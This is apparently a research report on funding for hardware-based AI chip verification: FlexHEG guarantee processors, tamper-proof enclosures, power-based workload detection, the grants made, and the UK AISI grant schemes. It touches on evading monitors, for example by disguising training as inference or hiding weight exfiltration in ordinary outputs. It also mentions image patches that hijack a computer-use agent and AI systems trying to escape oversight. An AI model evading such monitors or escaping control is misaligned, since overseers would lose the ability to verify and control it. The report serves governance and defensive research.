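The owner of a data centre has physical access to all of this equipment and may want to tamper with it. Longview Philanthropy therefore wanted enclosures that engineers could add to existing Nvidia GPUs. Tampering with a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark that an inspector can find later, like a broken seal. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect an intrusion and acts immediately, for example by erasing the chip's secret keys or disabling the chip.

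Designers have to choose how much to put in each enclosure. Petrie and Aarne explain that a large enclosure, such as one around a whole rack of servers, is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip. But the more chips it holds, the more often someone has to open it for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, if failures are independent, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs has about a 28% chance of needing at least one replacement within a year. Spare chips inside the rack would reduce how often it has to be opened, though this is easier with some network layouts than others.

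Heat is another problem. Some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts, and any opening for air or liquid cooling could also let an intruder in. Manufacturers already sell sealed security modules, but Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that only four products had the highest rating under the main US standard for them, and none was an AI accelerator. Longview Philanthropy thought AI chips would need new research, and said it would also fund people to plan a larger effort, such as a program at the US defence research agency DARPA.

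### FlexHEG, a chip that can prove many things

A location check can enforce only rules about location. Governments may later want new rules, and replacing millions of chips each time would be impractical. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposed chip design that would let a chip's governors update the rules it enforces. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. The Survival and Flourishing Fund referred applicants to an interim report on it from August 2024. The same four authors later published a fuller version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

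The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor, which is a small general-purpose processor with a published design, monitors the AI chip, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also required an interlock that forces every instruction to pass through the guarantee processor before it reaches the AI chip. It wanted a backup power source too, so that the sensors would keep working if someone unplugged the machine.

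Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations. The guarantee processor on each chip would count the operations behind each result and attach a signed receipt to it. When chips combined their results, their guarantee processors would combine the receipts too. If three groups of chips contributed 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 9 × 10^24. The final certificate would show only that training used fewer than 10^25 operations. The other country would learn that the developer obeyed the limit, but not how it trained the model.

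A country may also want proof that a rival has not secretly trained a large model. Petrie and colleagues propose accounting for all of a data centre's computing capacity. If receipts for permitted work add up to the whole capacity, there was none left for a secret project. This covers only the data centres that the verifying country knows about, so states would still need to track chips and look for hidden sites.

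FlexHEGs could also enforce rules by blocking prohibited jobs. States could agree that a rule takes effect only when a certain number of them have signed it. Chips might have to install an update about every three months to keep working, which would stop owners from ignoring new rules.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for outsiders to put the guarantee processor is the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Unlike the AI chip, the network card can be replaced by other companies, and it already handles data passing between servers. They estimate that encrypting everything an Nvidia H100 GPU sends to its neighbours would take only about 3% of its computing power.

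The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted documented prototypes within 12 months. It expected most components to start at level 2 to 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, between a concept and a laboratory test, and to reach level 6 or 7, a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions. It offered to pay more for faster work and, by default, required grantees to publish their designs and software openly. It made exceptions for parts such as tamper-evident seals, which might be less effective if everyone knew how they worked.

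Its planned budget could pay for parts of a FlexHEG but probably not a finished one. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a serious effort by outsiders would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the four main projects add up to at least 52 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. Longview Philanthropy considered a different approach, a focused research organisation with full-time engineers working in one place. It thought an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million might produce working FlexHEGs in two to three years. That looks optimistic given Petrie and Aarne's estimates, unless the new organisation raised much more.

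The design had also become less ambitious by then. Under the original concept, chips would enforce the rules by themselves, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund said that FlexHEGs would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. Petrie and colleagues came to think this was infeasible, at least for early versions, because it would require nearly flawless security in a technology that nobody had yet used in the real world. They expected early versions to need occasional inspections, and inspectors need a list of chips and their locations.

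### Which cheats can the hardware stop?

Longview Philanthropy took its account of the people who might cheat from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report that Open Philanthropy had also recommended to its applicants. The report sorts them into three groups:

- Minimal adversaries, such as typical private companies, are not actively looking for ways to break the rules.
- Covert adversaries will break the rules if they can avoid getting caught.
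- Overt adversaries, such as a rival state, may break them openly and care little about the consequences.

The funder thought that regulators could verify the behaviour of minimal adversaries without special hardware, and that HEMs probably could not stop overt ones. It saw covert adversaries as the best target because the hardware only has to make detection likely enough to deter them. Inspections, cameras and diplomatic penalties could add to the deterrent.

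The large scale of AI training makes this argument more persuasive. Suppose an inspector has only a 1% chance of detecting tampering on any one chip. If someone tampers with 1,000 chips and the chances are independent, the probability that the inspector detects none of it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But the chances may not be independent, because a method that leaves no trace on one chip may leave none on the others.

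Longview Philanthropy's focus fits export controls better than treaties, because smugglers want to avoid attention, while a state that decides to leave a treaty may no longer care who knows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set a higher standard and wanted FlexHEGs to resist even state-level adversaries. It aimed to make attacks too expensive to repeat across the tens of thousands of chips needed for frontier training, though it did not expect to make them impossible. For example, if a skilled team took a week to open one enclosure without setting off the response, opening 20,000 would take almost 400 team-years. Nobody knows the real figure, and although Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, they find it hard to estimate the cost for each additional device.

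### Surveillance, backdoors and chipmakers

A chip that reports on its owner could be used for surveillance. Longview Philanthropy therefore made privacy one of its criteria and gave strong priority to designs that check compliance on the chip itself. For export controls, a chip should reveal its country but not its exact location. The Survival and Flourishing Fund went further and wanted chips to receive rules without sending any data back unless the owner agreed. It also said the mechanisms would go into data-centre chips, not personal devices.

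These safeguards depend on who controls the updates. A government that can change a chip's rules could add one requiring the chip to report more. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have significant potential for abuse. They mainly propose either requiring several major states to approve each rule or building chips that can prove things but not enforce anything. They don't think early versions could reliably block abusive updates by technical means, and they note that whoever sets the rules may not want to limit their own power. Verification-only chips are more reassuring, although a government could still legally require owners to hand over the proofs.

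The designer or manufacturer might also hide a backdoor in the hardware that lets it spy on users or switch off their chips. The US and China would each have good reason to distrust a security device made in the other country. Longview Philanthropy accepted that this could be a significant barrier, but it did not prioritise work on detecting backdoors and offered to fund only surveys and position papers on the problem.

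In the FlexHEG reports, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another suggestion is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. A small, simple processor is much easier to audit than an entire AI chip, whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. The interlock lets the guarantee processor check what goes in and out of the AI chip without trusting the chip's internal workings. But adding components also creates risks, since a compromised one could be used for sabotage.

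Funders also have to consider whether these mechanisms can work without Nvidia and other chipmakers. Many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a manufacturer with no interest in a mechanism could refuse to install it. Longview Philanthropy expected that chipmakers might eventually design and make HEMs themselves, so it asked applicants to explain how their work would influence the industry. Outsiders could reduce the dependence on chipmakers, though not remove it, by building something to sell or add to existing chips, proving that an idea works, answering a technical question for future developers, or writing software protocols for using the mechanisms. Longview was willing to give grants to companies without taking a share in them.

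Even perfect hardware would have limits. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for security flaws in a computer system. The calculations are the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, so the chip cannot detect the difference. FlexHEGs would also miss projects small enough to run on ordinary chips.

### Paying people to break it

Longview Philanthropy offered money for adversarial testing, in which specialists try to defeat a mechanism so that its designers can fix the weaknesses. The funding covered new inventions, such as location checks and enclosures, and security features already on leading chips. The existing features matter because many HEMs rely on them. For example, offline licensing fails if the owner can overwrite the key the chip uses to check its licences. Longview was particularly interested in flaws that manufacturers cannot fix with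 a software update, since those fixes have to wait for the next generation of chips.

It was open to paying a dedicated team, running a closed competition that gave vetted experts plenty of time and equipment, or running an open competition. A closed competition brings in scarce skills, while an open one may attract people the organisers have never heard of. Its ideal applicant was an experienced team that would both test the hardware itself and run several competitions over time.

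The results also had to convince people without technical knowledge. That is difficult because a failed attack may only show that the attackers were weak, as with tests of AI models for dangerous abilities. A credible test would therefore have to report who took part, what access they had, how long they spent and whether they succeeded.

### Where the prototypes stand in 2026

Location verification is closest to use. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's announcement describes the software as opt-in, which limits its value against smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification on exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March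 2026 but was not yet law when Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September.

The method can only check chips that are installed and connected, so it would miss diversion during shipping or storage. It would be cheap, though estimates vary. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives less than $1 million over several years. Both cite the same 2024 study, and the higher figure is safer for planning. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) offers an early proof of concept for identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a built-in key.

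Power sensors have produced good results on a small scale. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes measurements of a single Nvidia H200 GPU running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Using 930 five-second recordings, the researchers distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models they had not used to develop the method. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved detector, built without data from the disguise being tested, caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises.

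A data centre is a much harder case because it contains thousands of chips doing different things. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector for whole data centres, but on simulated power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computing an operator could hide, given that every operation uses energy. For example, if the declared work could have used 90 to 100 units of energy and the meter shows 100, up to 10 units might have powered something else. Better sensors alone would not remove this uncertainty, because the inspector would also need to know more precisely how much energy the declared work uses.

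Work on outgoing data has produced designs but less hardware. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint in a secure facility, and look for undeclared work. The team has specified a gateway device to block hidden messages, and expects a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

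Tamper-resistant chips are the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but finds that versions built into strongly tamper-resistant hardware still need research and development. According to Petrie and Aarne, a FlexHEG prototype that measures power existed by April 2025, but it lacked the interlock that would let a guarantee processor see everything entering and leaving the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes existing trusted execution environments (walled-off parts of a processor) as practical now for protecting smaller models. Work to extend that protection to the largest models, which run across many GPUs, is unfinished.

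## Who received the chip-verification money, and what came of it?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $4.1 million in FlexHEG grants to nine organisations. Longview Philanthropy does not appear to have published any awards from its call. By October 2026, people with FlexHEG funding had reported testing a way to destroy a GPU before a thief can read its secrets, and had announced a live demonstration of a system to stop the theft of model weights. None of them seems to have shown a complete FlexHEG.

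### Dividing the FlexHEG money

Three funders paid for the round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.7 million; the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $1 million; and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the biotech company Recursion, gave $0.4 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the total exceeded its estimate of $1 million to $4 million.

Four "recommenders" assessed the applications. Two of them, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to let the fund publish their names. They used a method called the S-Process, short for "simulation process":

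1. For each application, every recommender enters how valuable an extra dollar would be at each level of funding.
2. Each funder enters how much it values letting each recommender allocate its money.
3. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money, and everyone can adjust their figures after discussion.
4. The funders settle the final sums.

If a recommender thinks a laboratory needs $300,000 to build a test rig and could do little with more, they would put a high value on each dollar up to $300,000 and a low value on the rest, so the simulation would tend to send further money elsewhere. The method favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This suits an unproven technology, but a large grant doesn't show that all four recommenders thought the project was good. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant, but none did.

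| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
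| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two-thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one-third) | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

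The fund said these were most of its final recommendations, but that some grants might fall through and it might add others later. The listed grants add up to the announced total, so any missing ones are probably small.

Tallinn's money went only to companies, and FLI's only to universities and non-profits. The fund doesn't explain this split. Companies received 74% of the money, and Earendil received a third of it across its two projects. Open Philanthropy had expected grants to companies to be rare under its governance call, so the FlexHEG round was probably better placed to reach hardware engineers in industry. However, the fund could pay companies and individuals only in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

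It is hard to tell what each recipient promised to build, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the purpose of every grant as general support, and only Earendil's project names give some idea of the work. The fund had told applicants to specify delivery dates and clear conditions for success. An acceptable result might be a filmed demonstration of a prototype, published with its software and circuit diagrams, or a report setting out a detailed design. The conditions may be in private grant agreements, in which case outsiders can't check whether recipients met them.

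### Grants outside the round

Tallinn also paid for FlexHEG prototypes through a committee that looks for projects itself instead of taking applications. For 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists $500,000 to the company Saturn Data, $200,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the LessWrong forum, and $100,000 to Jacob Lagerros, a co-founder of Lightcone. The page lists the Lagerros grant twice in identical terms, so these grants total $800,000 if the repeat is an error and $900,000 if he received two. Either total brings the FlexHEG money to about $5 million.

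The same committee gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The research could help officials decide how to use chip verification, but the grant did not fund its development. Tallinn also gave Mila $4 million that year for its wider work on safe AI, over a hundred times what Mila received in the FlexHEG round.

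### What happened to Longview's call?

Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million and kept its call open until 6 June 2025. It was also considering seed money in the same range for a focused research organisation (FRO) to build FlexHEGs, but the call did not describe this as extra money. One large grant to an FRO could therefore have used the whole budget, leaving nothing for location checks, bandwidth limiters or attempts to break existing chips.

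Applicants started with an expression of interest of up to 300 words. Longview aimed to reply within a month, help promising candidates write a full proposal, and decide within three months of receiving it. It judged proposals as a whole, using eight criteria. Five covered the call's overall priorities: early readiness, practical use, adoption by industry, privacy and resistance to tampering. The other three required a mechanism that could potentially scale to clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips with acceptable levels of added heat, delay and power use, a team with experience in fields such as hardware security and machine learning, and a plan for sharing the results, preferably as open-source code and designs.

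These criteria were stricter about practical use than those of the FlexHEG round, which was also open to designs on paper and challenges to the concept itself. Longview was more flexible about who could apply, accepting individuals, companies, universities and non-profits from any country.

Applicants who met the June deadline should have had an answer by about the end of 2025. Longview has marked the call as closed, but the call's page lists no recipients or sums, so it is unclear whether Longview spent $2 million, $10 million or some other amount. This may be because Longview advises donors, who might prefer to keep their grants private. Longview says it holds regular check-ins at which staff ask how a grant has performed against expectations and whether they would make it again. It may therefore know which approaches to chip verification have failed, but other funders cannot learn from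 this unless it shares the answers.

### A way to destroy the chip

In a February 2025 talk, about two months after the fund expected to finish awarding its grants, the inventor of the FlexHEG concept broke the question of its feasibility into six smaller problems and said that not all of them were completely solved (Dalrymple, 2025, *flexHEG*). He was optimistic about software, citing HACMS, a DARPA project from 2013 to 2017 that showed engineers could write software without exploitable bugs. The hardware had no such precedent, and three months later *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* listed protection against physical attacks, possibly including attacks by states, as an open challenge.

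One grantee presented *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025. He thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation for financial support, but did not specify which of the fund's grants had paid for the work.

Most designs respond to tampering by erasing the chip's secret keys. The speaker argued that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee, because an attacker with enough time could study an intact chip's design or extract secrets from it. Specialists had already proposed custom-made ways to destroy chips, but he wanted something cheaper, so he used small commercial explosive charges, handled by licensed staff at a permitted site.

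He reported eight tests, each with a different arrangement. Four destroyed the processor, one knocked it loose, and three failed or gave unclear results. He concluded that a well-placed charge could reliably destroy a GPU, but one test of each arrangement cannot establish reliability. Even if one arrangement worked 300 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, about 200 chips in a cluster of 20,000 would survive an attempt to destroy them all.

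He also used an Nvidia P100, a 2016 GPU whose packaging and cooling differ from those of current AI chips. The researchers triggered the charges themselves. They had yet to connect the charges to a sensor that detects tampering, build a container that would make the device safe to handle, or obtain a certificate allowing people to transport it. He described the approach as suitable for immediate use, which is hard to reconcile with the work that remained.

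False alarms would also be a problem, because an operator may be able to restore keys that were wrongly erased but can't recover a destroyed GPU. An explosive system would need to distinguish repairs from attacks far more reliably than one that only erases keys. The experiments are still useful to a funder because they show that destroying a chip is probably easier than reliably detecting an attack.

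### From prototypes to companies

TamperSec, which received $461,000, sells the enclosure itself. In a recruitment post on LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents modifications as small as a nanometre to AI chips, and so stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The company was hiring an electronic engineer, an embedded systems engineer and someone to develop the business, which suggests that it was growing. The post contains no test results. A buyer would want to know who had attacked the enclosure, with what equipment and for how long.

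Jacob Lagerros moved from working on FlexHEG prototypes to a company called Ulyssean. Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor, says Ulyssean was founded in 2025 and describes its business as software and hardware for AI data centres. In a notice for an October 2025 talk at Stanford University, *Preventing AI model-weight exfiltration with FPGAs and inference verification*, Lagerros (2025) announced a live demonstration of a way to protect model weights.

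Lagerros writes that to copy a frontier model, a thief needs its weights, its code and about a dozen powerful chips. Code and chips are fairly easy to get, so the weights are the best thing to defend. They can take up terabytes and don't need to leave the data centre. But the same data centre may serve tens of millions of users, and a thief could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers.

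Lagerros proposes filtering outgoing traffic through devices built with FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Machine-learning techniques would then verify that the traffic is genuine. If this works, developers could protect their weights without limiting bandwidth so strictly that they cut off users. Lagerros said he was aiming for a system that is fast, secure against very sophisticated attackers and easy to add to existing data centres, but the notice included no measurements. People at the talk may have seen a working device, but a demonstration run by its inventor cannot show that an expert thief would fail.

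FlexHEG was originally meant to let rival governments check each other's compliance, but his company shows how its funding can lead to a different product. Protecting weights is easier to sell because AI developers have their own reasons to pay for it. Some parts would be useful for both purposes, since a trustworthy device that inspects outgoing traffic could also give a regulator evidence. But a company selling to AI developers has little reason to build the part that would let foreign governments agree on rules and update them.

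### Events, and grants with no visible results

The Center for AI Safety received $22,000 in the round, enough to pay one engineer for about a month. In May 2026 it and FAR.AI, another AI safety non-profit, hosted a workshop on assurance and verification alongside a major academic conference on computer security. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers attended. The workshop covered how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI models without unrestricted access to the weights or the company's infrastructure. Longview had wanted to fund this kind of meeting because specialists in hardware security, cryptography and machine learning rarely meet, but no public record shows that either funder paid for this one.

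The grants to Amodo Design, Earendil, Mila and the four universities make up 88% of the round, but no public prototype or paper is clearly linked to them. The fund wanted prototypes within 12 months and, with some exceptions, open publication, so some results should have appeared by early 2026. However, academic papers can take more than a year to appear, and their titles may not mention FlexHEGs, so people outside the fund cannot yet tell whether these grants succeeded or failed.

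ARIA, not the fund, commissioned the best-known publications on the subject, a three-part study of FlexHEGs that Petrie and Aarne worked on. Counting these reports among the results of the round would therefore overstate what it produced. In the part published in June 2025, Petrie and colleagues still described the system as something that could be built into AI chips, not as something that existed.

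### How much engineering could the money buy?

Longview acknowledged that a FlexHEG would need "many person-years" of work but gave no number. A rough estimate of what the grants could buy needs an assumption about cost. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, including salary, overheads and ordinary equipment, the FlexHEG round paid for:

$4,099,000 ÷ $250,000 per year = 16.4 engineer-years

The true cost could differ because university researchers usually cost less and experienced chip-security engineers in California can cost much more. The money would pay for 27 engineer-years at $150,000 each, or 10 at $400,000. Tallinn's separate grants would add between two and six.

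Petrie and Aarne estimated that the four main projects would take at least 52 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. Even with the lowest salaries and all of Tallinn's grants, the money would pay for about 33 engineer-years, less than two-thirds of that estimate. At $250,000 per engineer-year, it would pay for about 20, or less than 40%. Some of the grants probably also paid for other work, such as standards, so the real share is likely smaller.

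The money was also spread thinly. Earendil's two grants would pay for about five engineers for a year, Amodo Design's for the same number, and TamperSec's for two. Each of these teams could plausibly make progress on one part of the design, but the fund hoped for prototypes that work in realistic conditions, which requires fitting the parts together. The round was open to integration proposals and offered recipients a loose community, but no grant on the list clearly pays for integration.

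Longview's call could have made up much of the difference. At $250,000 per engineer-year, its $2 million minimum would pay for 8 engineer-years and its $10 million maximum for 40, enough for a three-year FRO to employ fewer than three people or about 13. The maximum, together with the $5 million from the fund and Tallinn, would pay for about 60 engineer-years. That is slightly more than Petrie and Aarne's minimum, but only if both funders had spent everything on FlexHEGs and had not paid for the same work twice. Longview is unlikely to have spent everything on FlexHEGs, because it prioritized mechanisms that could be ready within five years over any that required new chips.

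### The missing organisation and later private money

There is no sign that anyone has founded the FRO Longview described. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, who also co-wrote the FlexHEG reports, recommend a publicly backed DARPA-style program or an FRO to develop the technology openly. Their recommendation suggests that no well-funded organisation is already doing the work. They argue that chips able to prove how people use them would reduce security risks, making governments and companies more willing to let AI spread. This gives governments a commercial reason to pay as well as a diplomatic one.

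The closest thing to a known recipient is a small team listed in a directory run by the technology company Protocol Labs. The team is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that could enforce export controls or safety tests on the chip itself and disable the chip after a violation. It reports holding workshops, showing prototypes at an AI security forum and elsewhere, and raising seed money from philanthropists. The entry does not include the team's name, its donors or the amount. The team might be one of the recipients in the FlexHEG round, in which case its seed money is already in the total.

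Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund nor Longview seems to have announced a second call on chip verification by October 2026. Other private money has come in, but the sums are mostly unknown. The Good Forever Foundation helped fund the work on destroying GPUs, and Lagerros says Ulyssean's backers include leaders from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. The investors' interest suggests a market for some of this technology, though probably more for protecting companies' models than for verifying treaties.

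In another private effort, former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage launched a non-profit institute in January 2026 that calls for independent audits of frontier models (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). He thinks investors may start to demand audits because they are putting millions or billions of dollars into AI companies. If a developer went public without an auditor and something then went wrong, its shareholders could sue. He also expects that regulation or international agreements could make audits compulsory. Audits mostly require people who can examine a company's models and safety practices, so this demand would do little for chip hardware unless auditors also began to ask for proof from the chips.

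## What have the UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes funded?

The UK government has also funded AI governance research, partly through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful models before companies release them. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has run three grant schemes since 2024. Technical AI governance was a small part of what they funded. Only one of the 20 projects in the first scheme clearly belongs to the field.

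| Scheme | Open to applicants | Budget | Grant size | Applications | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October to November 2024 | £8.5 million announced, £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March to August 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Over 100 in the first three months | No public list |
| Alignment Project | July to September 2025 | Over £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 | About 60 |

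### What the systemic safety scheme was for

AISI announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* set out a plan to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite bids for more substantial research. AISI used "systemic safety" to mean protection against the risks of using AI across society, rather than the dangers of any single model.

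AISI gave the example of misinformation, where helping people recognise content they could trust was in scope but retraining a model to make fewer false statements was not. Reuel and colleagues draw a similar line around technical AI governance. AISI also wanted projects relevant to the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced AI that might take much longer to arrive. Coefficient Giving's governance call had been limited to catastrophic risks, so someone studying AI failures in hospitals or banks had a better chance of AISI funding.

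The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* lists ten sectors, from education to energy, and five cross-cutting topics, including technical and institutional governance tools. AISI suggested designing hardware or software that would let the people responsible for a risk monitor it in real time without invading privacy, and cited 2024 work by Aarne, who later co-wrote the FlexHEG reports. It also suggested "circuit-breaking" algorithms, which would presumably interrupt a system when something goes wrong.

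Two more of the five topics overlapped with the field. Under monitoring, AISI asked how people who discover a risk could tell those able to deal with it, for example through incident reports. Under infrastructure for AI agents, it asked how to give agents identifiers and log their actions. If an agent flooded a hospital with false bookings, an identifier could help the hospital trace whoever was running it. The scheme counts as a partial program because AISI named governance tools as one of several purposes.

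The call opened on 15 October 2024 and closed six weeks later. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, with the rest of the £8.5 million to follow in later phases. Applicants had to be based in the UK but could bring in partners from abroad. AISI ran the scheme with two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK.

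More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged them on merit and potential impact, and AISI made the final decisions. About one in 15 applicants succeeded. AISI has not published the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether few people proposed governance tools or the reviewers preferred other subjects.

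### How many of the 20 projects are technical governance?

The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists each project's leaders, organisations and title, and briefly describes the whole portfolio. The table places each project under the capacity in Reuel and Bucknall's grid that it fits best. This is partly guesswork, because it is hard to tell a project's methods from its title.

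| Capacity | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Oxford (agents that operate computers); Edinburgh (agents in games); King's College London (cooperation between agents); Leeds (agents in telecoms); Coventry (synthetic data for self-driving cars); Southampton (models that work out where a photo was taken); Glasgow (AI in wearable devices); Alan Turing Institute (disinformation during security incidents) | 8 |
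| Access | None | 0 |
| Verification | None | 0 |
| Security | Imperial College London (confidential and certified inference) | 1 |
| Operationalization | Cambridge (AI in the public sector); Newton's Tree (oversight of language models in clinics); Health and Safety Executive (AI in high-hazard industries) | 3 |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Nottingham (investigating AI incidents) | 1 |
| No clear fit | Edinburgh (investment strategies); King's College London (workforce skills); Queen Mary (safety at work); East Anglia (accountability); Ulster (AI in judicial decisions); Oxford (reliability of information); Oxford (AI and hard choices) | 7 |

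A project can fit a row of the grid without being technical governance. Most of the assessment projects study how AI agents behave or what harm a product might do, and developers are as likely as regulators to use the results.

The Imperial College project is the only clear case. Four others are plausible because their titles suggest work that an inspector or regulator would use. Oxford's project on agents includes certification, and Newton's Tree is working on oversight of clinical AI. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is designing processes for investigating AI incidents, which could supply details missing from databases built from news articles. Scientists at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, are doing the fourth project.

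By this count, between one and five of the 20 projects are on technical governance. AISI did not publish the size of each grant, but grants were capped at £200,000, so the scheme spent at most £1 million on the field and possibly less than £200,000.

### Running a model that nobody can spy on

The Imperial College project, C3Infer, led by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi, deals with a weakness of trusted execution environments. These are isolated parts of a processor that can produce a signed statement of which code they are running, a process called attestation. Designers normally keep that code small, because any flaw in it could expose the secrets inside. An AI service is hard to keep small because it combines a model, the software that runs it and often several filters.

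c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference* describes how to protect a service further by dividing it into compartments, restricting which ones can communicate, and having the hardware attest to those restrictions as well as to the code.

Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a company's model, and a regulator wants to confirm that the company has left its safety filter on. One compartment could hold the filter and another the model. The attestation would show that every note has to pass through the filter to reach the model, and that the model's compartment has no channel to the company's staff. A flaw in the model's software would then be less dangerous, because any notes it exposed could not reach the staff. A rule about safety filters would need this kind of proof.

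The team's publications include a December 2025 paper by Sina Abdollahi and colleagues on sharing memory safely between confidential virtual machines, which are software-based computers whose contents stay hidden from whoever owns the physical machine. It builds on a security design for Arm processors. A regulator probably couldn't apply this work to the largest models yet, which is also true of existing trusted execution environments.

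### Results, and a second phase that never appeared

AISI expected the 20 projects to produce findings over 12 months. It does not appear to have published an account of what they achieved, so the evidence has to come from the researchers. An early example is *MIP against Agent* (2025), a paper on how malicious patches in an image can hijack an AI agent that operates a computer. Its acknowledgements list a "UK AISI Fast Grant" to Adel Bibi, one of the leaders of the Oxford project on such agents. The paper appeared in March 2025, about a month after the first grants were due, so most of the work was probably done before the funding arrived.

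There is no sign that the second phase took place. AISI's 2026 grants page, reproduced in Granted AI's *AISI AI Safety Challenge Fund*, lists three programs, all closed, and mentions only the "first 20 projects" under the systemic grants. That leaves £4.5 million of the announced budget unaccounted for. AISI opened the £5 million Challenge Fund a few weeks after it was due to award the first systemic grants. The similar sums suggest that the money may have moved there, though the government never said so.

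### The Challenge Fund

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 as the first grant fund under the institute's new name. The government's emphasis also shifted, in line with that name, from the general effects of AI on hospitals, schools and workplaces to threats to national security, misuse of AI and human control over autonomous systems.

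AISI had four priority areas:

- safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model
- control, which keeps an AI system under human oversight even if it tries to escape it
- alignment
- societal resilience, which helps services such as banks and power grids withstand AI failures and attacks

Researchers at universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply, and other subjects were eligible if they were relevant to safe and secure AI. AISI gave priority to work that needed its money to go ahead. It told applicants that it might use their findings when testing models and advising on AI policy and international governance. The fund therefore counts as a partial program, though the case for including it is weaker than for the systemic scheme. Research on testing safeguards meets the intended-use criterion fairly easily because the funder is a government evaluator.

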